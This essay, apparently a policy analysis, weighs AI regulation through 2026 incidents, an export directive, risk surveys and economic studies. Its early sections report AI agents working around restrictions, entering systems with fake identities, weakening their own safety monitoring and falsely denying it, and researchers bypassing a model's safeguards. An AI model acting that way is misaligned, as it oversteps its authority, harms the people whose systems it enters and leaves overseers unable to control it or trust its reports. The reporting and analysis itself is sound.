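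In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On October 9 Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

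Moving the tests to a government laboratory would not by itself have prevented such incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests. Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that one agent had created fake online identities to get into secure systems.

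### What a duty to report would have changed

In 2023 no American law required developers to report incidents like these. By the summer of 2026 California required such reports, but the requirement probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. Under the state's definition, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. For many of the cases OpenAI published, it would be debatable at best whether they qualify.

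A broader law could have given developers 15 days to notify the owner of any system their agents entered without permission. If that period began at the breach, the deadline in the Medicare case would have been July 3, and OpenAI would have missed it by 69 days. California counts its 15 days from discovery, and under that rule OpenAI might have complied if it found the breach only in late August. But counting from discovery would have encouraged the company to look less carefully, unless the law also required monitoring.

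A year earlier, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposed a remedy for part of this, recommending that developers keep records of what their agents do, which tools they use and how the systems work, and give these to investigators on request. Investigators could then at least establish when a company could have known. This would cost little compared with a licence, and OpenAI itself has said that standards for sharing incidents are overdue. A duty to report seems the easiest to justify of all the rules these cases suggest.

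Companies would still be responsible for discovering and disclosing incidents. In October OpenAI published four more cases, two of which it classed as critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that the company had not discovered or disclosed those two until months later. Days afterwards OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Prompt reporting would therefore not have given officials a better explanation.

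### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outsiders learn about many such problems from employees, which is why an OpenAI announcement on October 9, 2026 attracted so much attention. The company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

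The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a joint letter, the researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

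The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real safety concern, and a company can enforce the rule because of the breach or because of the concern. Outsiders cannot tell which reason OpenAI had without seeing the messages and knowing how it treated similar breaches on other subjects.

California's ban on punishing employees who raise safety concerns was in force by then. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, if the employee reasonably believes there is a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list. If the conversations with METR were the cause, the three may have had little protection under that law, even if everything they say is true. A rule that made outside evaluation compulsory could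 also have protected staff who talk to the evaluators, but neither such a rule nor the California law existed in 2023.

### Models held back without a legal order

Companies also stopped or delayed work that no law prevented. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September, when its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

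On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

These decisions cost money, and the simplest race models would not predict them. They are the best evidence that developers will sometimes put safety ahead of speed without being forced to. Their effect on the field as a whole may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its reaction to Amodei's essay that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is less than a tenth of the delay, presumably because competitors and Anthropic's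 smaller-scale research continue in the meantime.

A rule covering every developer could have made the same delay much more useful, but also much more burdensome, since all of their customers would have waited.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Whether that is alarming depends on how many tasks the agents performed, since 19 cases would be a lot in 1,000 tasks but very few in 100 million. The count also depends on how hard a company looks for incidents and how much it admits, so a developer with no published incidents may have no monitoring. The rise in reports since September is partly due to OpenAI's new disclosure policy. The public record also overstates restraint, because companies announce the models they hold back but have no reason to announce that they released one despite a worrying test.

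Sceptics can point out that none of these incidents caused a known death or serious injury, let alone a catastrophe. This is real evidence, but its strength is easy to calculate and not great. Suppose that at the start of 2023 someone thought the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe was equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The probability of four years without one is

0.99⁴ = 96% if the yearly chance is 1%

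0.90⁴ = 66% if the yearly chance is 10%

After four quiet years, the person should lower the weight on the higher figure from 50% to 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.96), or about 41%. The example assumes a constant risk, but the models of 2023 could do far less than those of 2026, so the early quiet years are even weaker evidence about the present.

The minor incidents show that certain failures are possible. In 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI made "significant efforts" to build safety into its systems at every level, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalled the remark after the Hugging Face attack. He may have been sincere, but three years later the company's models attacked another firm for days without OpenAI noticing.

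### The directive of June 12, 2026

The US government used export law for its most forceful intervention against a frontier model, ten days after President Trump had signed an order that seemed to rule out such a step. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, which created the government's voluntary review, stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had helped to keep the review voluntary.

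| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| June 12, 1:15 p.m. | Officials telephone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement by letter |
| June 23 | A company called Legion Legaltech challenges the directive in court |
| June 26 | The department lets about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again |
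| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only for defensive cybersecurity. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could share either model with foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report, said the ban covered even foreigners with green cards, but the definition in the export regulations excludes lawful permanent residents.

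### The evidence against Fable 5

The letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Sacks described this as making a cyber weapon operable. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on the conversations denied this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss it.

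Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same evening. The company objected that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It argued that if governments applied this standard to everyone, they would halt nearly all new frontier releases. In Anthropic's later tests, every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

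Those were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. But several officials also told The New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading and that OpenAI's best public model had the same abilities. The Commerce Department's review of Fable before the release had found no significant concern. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position on this demonstration. It does not rule out that the bypass could have reached something worse, and the government may have had evidence it did not publish.

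The government's directive led Anthropic to train a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) pointed out that the National Security Agency and many companies had meanwhile lost a tool they were using to find and repair flaws. The directive did not cover Chinese models that anyone could download, which were beginning to show similar abilities.

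### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick sent what the department calls an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called Lutnick's letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and thought the legal authority plausible.

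A customer who types a question into Fable never receives the model, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer comes back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that this looks like cloud computing, which the department has long treated as a service outside the export rules. Also, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses in particular countries, but the directive covered every foreign national and named no such use.

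The department could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions and training another model on the replies, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. But in the closest comparable case, compiled software, the export rules do not treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code. Rozenshtein suggested instead treating the dangerous answers themselves as controlled technology, which would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

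The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the directive, arguing that export controls work only where there is a physical bottleneck. This is a good objection for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, but a weak one for models that run on their developer's servers, as Anthropic showed when it switched off both models worldwide by midnight.

### Discretion or a statute

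The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and it had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. These facts do not show that the security concern was a pretext, but Anthropic could not tell whether it was, because the letter set no standard that the company could meet or dispute.

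People who want stronger regulation and people who fear it can both use this case. A sceptic can argue that it shows officials using the power to stop a model in an afternoon, on disputed evidence, against a company they dislike. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, agreed in comments to Defense One that the decision did not meet the standard of a consistent, rules-based process, but he still thought the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations. Anthropic took the same position and asked for a process set in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

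A statute could have required written evidence, a chance to reply and the same treatment for OpenAI. It would also have needed a way to measure how serious a bypass is, which the industry lacked. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic is not a neutral author, but officials, who gave no explanation in June, could use its scale to explain a decision.

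The directive also made the voluntary review harder to refuse. Developers had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate regardless of the June 2 order's terms on licences. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited access to three of its GPT-5.6 models after talking with officials, but said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

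The same legal tools existed in 2023. The export statute dates from 2018, and the department sent "is informed" letters about AI chips in 2022. American officials could have tried to take GPT-4 off the market in the same way, although hardly anyone discussed it. They would have had no government testing of the model to justify it, and the argument that using a chatbot is an export would have been just as doubtful.

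## Surveys of experts and the public

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability of one from past cases. Researchers who want an estimate have had to ask people for their judgment.

### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how much harm they expected from AI by 2030. They used the Delphi method, which surveys experts in rounds. The experts first answered in September 2025. In October and November they saw how the others had answered, read their anonymous comments and could revise their own estimates. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

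The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so some risks had far more raters than others. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm under each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they are doing and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

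The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. According to the scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to choose the highest level that any type of harm would reach. A purely financial loss of that size therefore counted, although $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output and Hurricane Katrina cost more. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, that would be a catastrophe on this scale, even in a future that was good overall.

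The table shows the average chance of catastrophe within five years for seven of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 14% | between 5% and 10% |
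| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing to develop AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "Governance failure" means regulation and oversight that cannot keep up with the technology. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives the 14% figure for governance failure, which matches the range in the study. The second figure for that risk must be between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and only five stayed above 10%.

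The 14% does not measure how dangerous weak regulation is. An expert who put the figure at 40% explained that governance failure leads to racing and unsafe releases, which then cause the harm. The same catastrophe could therefore count under governance failure, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities. Peter Slattery, who helped lead the study, similarly told Kristin Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that competition is a risk "that creates other risks".

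Because of this overlap, the researchers warned against combining the figures, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Adding the figures for the five risks that the panel considered most severe would give 90%, which no expert endorsed. The study did not ask for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe.

### What the second scenario measures

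The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by 9.5 percentage points between the scenarios. It is tempting to treat the two figures as p and q, the chances of catastrophe without and with a rule. If a catastrophe cost exactly $100 billion, the fall would be worth

0.095 × $100 billion = $9.5 billion

and any set of rules that cost less would be worth having. But the panel did not estimate the effect of any set of rules. The second scenario includes voluntary efforts by companies, so a developer that improves its own tests contributes to the fall just as a new law would.

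Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept the scenario vague because they worried that details such as a share of GDP would influence the answers. They accepted that experts may have pictured different policies. One might have imagined a licence for every frontier model, and another better spam filters.

The experts also rated both scenarios. In the second, people were making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, so almost anyone would give a lower number. The fall was statistically significant for all 24 risks, which is good evidence that the experts expected such efforts to help, but not of how much the efforts would help. The falls were generally largest for the risks with the highest starting figures, perhaps only because those figures had further to fall.

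The panel also did not rate the constraints of 2023. By September 2025, when the survey began, the EU's duties for new general-purpose models had started to apply and most leading developers had safety frameworks, so "business as usual" included both. Someone who thinks these measures helped should expect a higher figure had the constraints stayed as they were in 2023, but the study does not show how much higher.

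The panel also rated developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all of the risks, and users and the public as the most vulnerable to them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the need to back developers' voluntary action with rules and enforcement among the implications that "experts point to".

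Saeri and colleagues' conclusion goes beyond their survey, which did not cover whether voluntary action would be enough or which measures would work. Their definition of responsibility combined who should act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm, so an expert could rate governments as highly responsible without wanting a new law. They reached their conclusion by adding the familiar argument that a careful developer bears the burden of its caution while everyone shares the benefit. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests more on that argument than on the survey.

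### Who joins such panels

The researchers could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of the recipients (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through a public form or professional networks. Nearly all had at least two years' experience working on AI risk, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. Many later became co-authors of the paper.

People who have looked into AI and found little to fear are less likely to work on its dangers, or to answer a survey that asks them to rate 24 of them. If, for illustration, the 20% who answered put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% on average and everyone else would have said 5%, the average for all the people invited would be 8.3%. Nobody knows what the others would have said, and some were presumably too busy to answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and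 that people who rate only their own speciality may be especially worried about it.

An average can also hide disagreement. If four experts say 5% and a fifth says 87.5%, the average is 21.5%, which is not close to anyone's estimate. The panel's members disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, so the table probably makes them look more united than they were.

Vasco Grilo raised a different problem in a comment on a summary by Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, asking how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all causes and not just AI. If they hardly changed, AI might just have become associated with dangers that already existed. This is a good objection for risks such as inequality and disinformation, where AI adds to an old problem and experts may have counted the whole problem. It is weaker for the risk of an AI system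 pursuing its own goals, since nothing else could cause that harm.

The panel is still useful. If we ignored everyone who studies a danger because they worry about it, we would have to rely on people who had not studied it. But the way the panel was chosen is a good reason to compare it with groups chosen in other ways.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. All had published in leading AI conferences and journals, whether or not they worked on risk, and about 15% of those invited responded. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI. A specific version of an event cannot be more likely than the event in general, so the wording alone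 apparently doubled the estimate.

In 2023, the year of the pause letter, the same researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. About 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and the rest preferred the current pace.

### Forecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, to try to settle such disagreements by having people argue. According to Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's accounts, the participants were 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually well. They worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

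The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presented the results in July 2023. The table gives the median forecasts for AI by the year 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* noted that the organisers had expected experts and superforecasters to converge on good predictions, but that they did not. After months of discussion, the AI experts' estimates were about six to eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

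These figures are lower than the Delphi panel's, but much of the difference comes from the definitions. Killing 10% of humanity means about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi threshold. The tournament's experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people regard AI as one of the greatest dangers.

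Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 that resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. On AI, both had expected too little, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities they had given to the scores that language models actually reached:

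| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Multiplying the ratios for the three tests gives

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) ≈ 17

so if the tests were independent, the results would be 17 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. They were far from independent, since all three depended on how fast the same kind of model improved. The experts still deserve some credit for being less surprised, and people who relied on the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk should trust them a little less. But predicting test scores is different from predicting whether a capable model will kill people, and nobody has a record of predicting that.

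The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with a smaller group of people who were worried about AI or sceptical of the danger. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither side changed its estimates much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also describes a search for events in the next few years that might bring the sides together. The participants expected that learning the outcome of one of the best questions about such events would narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

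The sceptics and the worried group were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about timing and the kind of harm. Timing matters for regulation because someone who expects the danger in two centuries has little reason to want a licensing law in 2023.

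### Practices that experts recommended in 2023

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on precautions. In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build AGI should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Fifty-one replied, including Allan Dafoe and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind.

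The experts rated 50 statements and on average agreed with every one. Five practices each had 98% agreement: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit models, restricting unsafe uses, and red-teaming. Average agreement was, if anything, higher among company staff than among the other experts.

The survey appeared two months before the White House commitments, so companies could not easily claim that nobody knew what good practice was. Wang and colleagues' audit of those commitments found that most companies could not show they had tested for all the listed dangers, so a lack of knowledge was evidently not the main obstacle.

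But it is easy to agree with sensible precautions when nobody mentions their drawbacks. The survey did not ask whether an audit would be worth a three-month delay, or whether a company should commission one if its competitors did not. It also asked what companies should do, not what the law should require, so a respondent could agree with all 50 statements and still oppose every AI bill in Congress.

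### Public opinion

Polls have found majority support among Americans for a pause in AI development, although the level of support depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023, after YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause because of profound risks to society, 69% said they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The same month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording and estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

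Rethink Priorities found that 70% of respondents wanted the government to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Yet 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives. Support for regulation was broad in 2023, but few people seem to have felt strongly enough to put much pressure on Congress.

In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. This is better evidence than a question with no trade-off would provide, though "more slowly" is a mild description of the downside. A question that mentioned delayed medical treatments or a Chinese lead in AI might have produced a smaller majority.

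In a 2024 survey published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked the public and AI experts whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not far enough. Among the public, 58% chose "not far enough" and 21% chose "too far". Among the experts, 56% chose "not far enough", even though they were far more optimistic about AI. 56% of the experts expected it to benefit the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Dislike of the technology therefore doesn't fully explain why people want more regulation.

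These majorities weaken any claim that the light rules of 2023 reflected what voters wanted. They are not evidence that AI is dangerous, since most respondents had no special knowledge of it. They also give little guidance on what to do about frontier models, because Pew asked about the use of AI, and people worried about faked videos would have chosen the same answer as people worried about engineered viruses.

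## Economic studies: does regulation slow useful progress?

Most Americans in Gallup's 2025 survey would accept slower AI development in return for safety rules, but Gallup didn't specify how much slower. The benefits people lose to delay are probably the largest part of K, the cost of a rule in the inequality (p − q) × H > K. Economists have measured similar losses from other kinds of regulation.

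### The case against delay

In June 2023 the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay in which its co-founder Marc Andreessen called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, Andreessen (2023) went further, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". His main precedent was nuclear power, and he blamed the precautionary principle for keeping it from large-scale civilian use. That principle is roughly the idea that a technology's promoters must first show it is safe.

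Andreessen also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. If that held for AI, a delay that cost a developer $1 billion would cost everyone else $49 billion. This is the external-cost argument in reverse, since a developer also has little financial reason to count most of the good its products do. Its profits are therefore not a measure of whether it is moving too fast or too slowly.

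Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and by asking about the lives that AI might end. The first question is fair for specialised medical software, which the pause letter did not cover. It is less convincing for general-purpose models, which may also speed up medical research. The second question exposes a gap in Andreessen's argument, because he counted the deaths from delaying AI but left out those that rushing it might cause.

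### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, has tried to count both the risks of building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the harm from delaying it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might learn to cure ageing.

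Suppose that the average person has 40 years left to live. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now rather than never raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If the technology raised the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%, so the result depends heavily on a cure for ageing.

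Few regulators propose "never", so Bostrom's second model is more relevant. Here safety research lowers the risk by a fixed share g each year, while people keep dying of other causes. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[x × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where x is the risk today, r = −ln(1 − g), and m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these waits:

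| Risk today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more than a person's chance of dying from something else that year. When research is slow, the wait can end while the danger is still very high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the launch should happen under this rule when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%.

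Several of the calculation's assumptions make shorter delays look better. For example, it counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept longer delays, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that counting them could justify even very long delays. Valuing each future year of life 3% less than the one before lengthens the 8-month wait to 2.6 years. Risk aversion is another reason to wait, as few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

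The model's death rate is also too high. It assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year, which would be about 200 million deaths, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The model therefore overstates the harm of a short wait by a factor of about three. With a realistic death rate, the 8-month wait would become several years.

Bostrom's argument is still serious because it shows that delay harms some people. A person with two years to live has much more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, and Bostrom noted that giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally favour speed.

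Bostrom suggested the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he did not draw a policy from the models. Developers would move quickly to the necessary capability, then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. On this view, a pause in 2023 would have been too early. He also warned that a pause could push work into secret or military projects, or let chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, so that capabilities jumped when it ended.

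A late pause requires someone who is able and willing to stop at that point. The race models give reasons to doubt that a company would stop voluntarily, and in 2023 no American authority clearly had the power to force it to. In another version of the model, which includes safety tests, the best policy is to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly. This resembles a law that ties release to test results. Bostrom thought such a law might be better than a ban in theory, but doubted that officials could write precise enough criteria.

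GPT-4 could not cure ageing or kill everyone, so estimates of the harm from delaying a similar model have to be based on more ordinary losses.

### What earlier rules cost

French labour law becomes much stricter when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason to stay small, which weakens its incentive to invent something that would make it grow.

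*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this limit to measure the effect of regulation. It found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Because those companies might differ from others in some other way, the researchers also looked at how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Companies generally innovated more, but the response was much weaker among those just below the limit.

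They then used a model of economic growth to estimate the effect on the whole country. The rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After ten years, the economy would be about 1% smaller than without the rules. They estimated a total loss of at least 2.2% of consumption.

These are large losses for rules that do not restrict any technology. However, Aghion and colleagues found that the rules discouraged only incremental inventions. A company that was going to cross the limit anyway had reason to aim for something big. The lives Andreessen worried about depend more on breakthroughs than on small improvements, so the overall figure of 5.7% may overstate the loss that matters to his argument. Other studies differ on the direction of the effect. Aghion and colleagues cited one which found that stronger job protection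 in American states increased innovation, and another which found that such protection harmed radical inventions but not incremental ones.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to have had a much larger effect on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the law took effect in May 2018, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

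Many of the apps that disappeared probably had few users. The new apps that were never released are a greater loss, because developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy. Apps became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

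The law applied to any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever its developer was, so the researchers had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. Their figures may include the effects of other changes in Google's store. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This supports the finding that the law drove apps out, but it is weak evidence for a loss as large as one third. However, the survey missed developers who had already left the business.

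The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied the same law's effect on venture capital. After the law took effect, European start-ups received fewer investments, and less money in each, relative to American start-ups. An early version of their paper estimated that the number of deals fell by 17.6% and the average deal size by 39.6%. Some investors may have moved their money from Europe to the United States, in which case the comparison overstates how much investment was lost worldwide.

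Only one natural experiment from 2023 involved access to a frontier developer's chatbot. When Italy's privacy regulator issued its order against ChatGPT, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' output in Italy with output elsewhere in Europe, using hourly data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, although ChatGPT remained blocked for four weeks.

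Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so the programmers had probably regained access to ChatGPT within two days rather than learned to work without it. The study had therefore mostly measured the disruption while they found a way around the ban. In a later version with more than 36,000 users, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. An effective ban would probably disrupt programming much more in 2026, now that many programmers rely on AI for much of their work.

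### Few developers, many users

A rule on frontier training would bind only a handful of companies, whereas the French and European laws affected thousands. Those laws did much of their damage by discouraging small companies from growing or launching a product. A $100,000 compliance bill can shut down an app with two developers but is trivial for a company that spends $500 million on a training run. Even a $10 million audit would add only 2% to the cost of that run. The losses among apps are therefore a poor guide to what frontier rules would cost the companies they bind.

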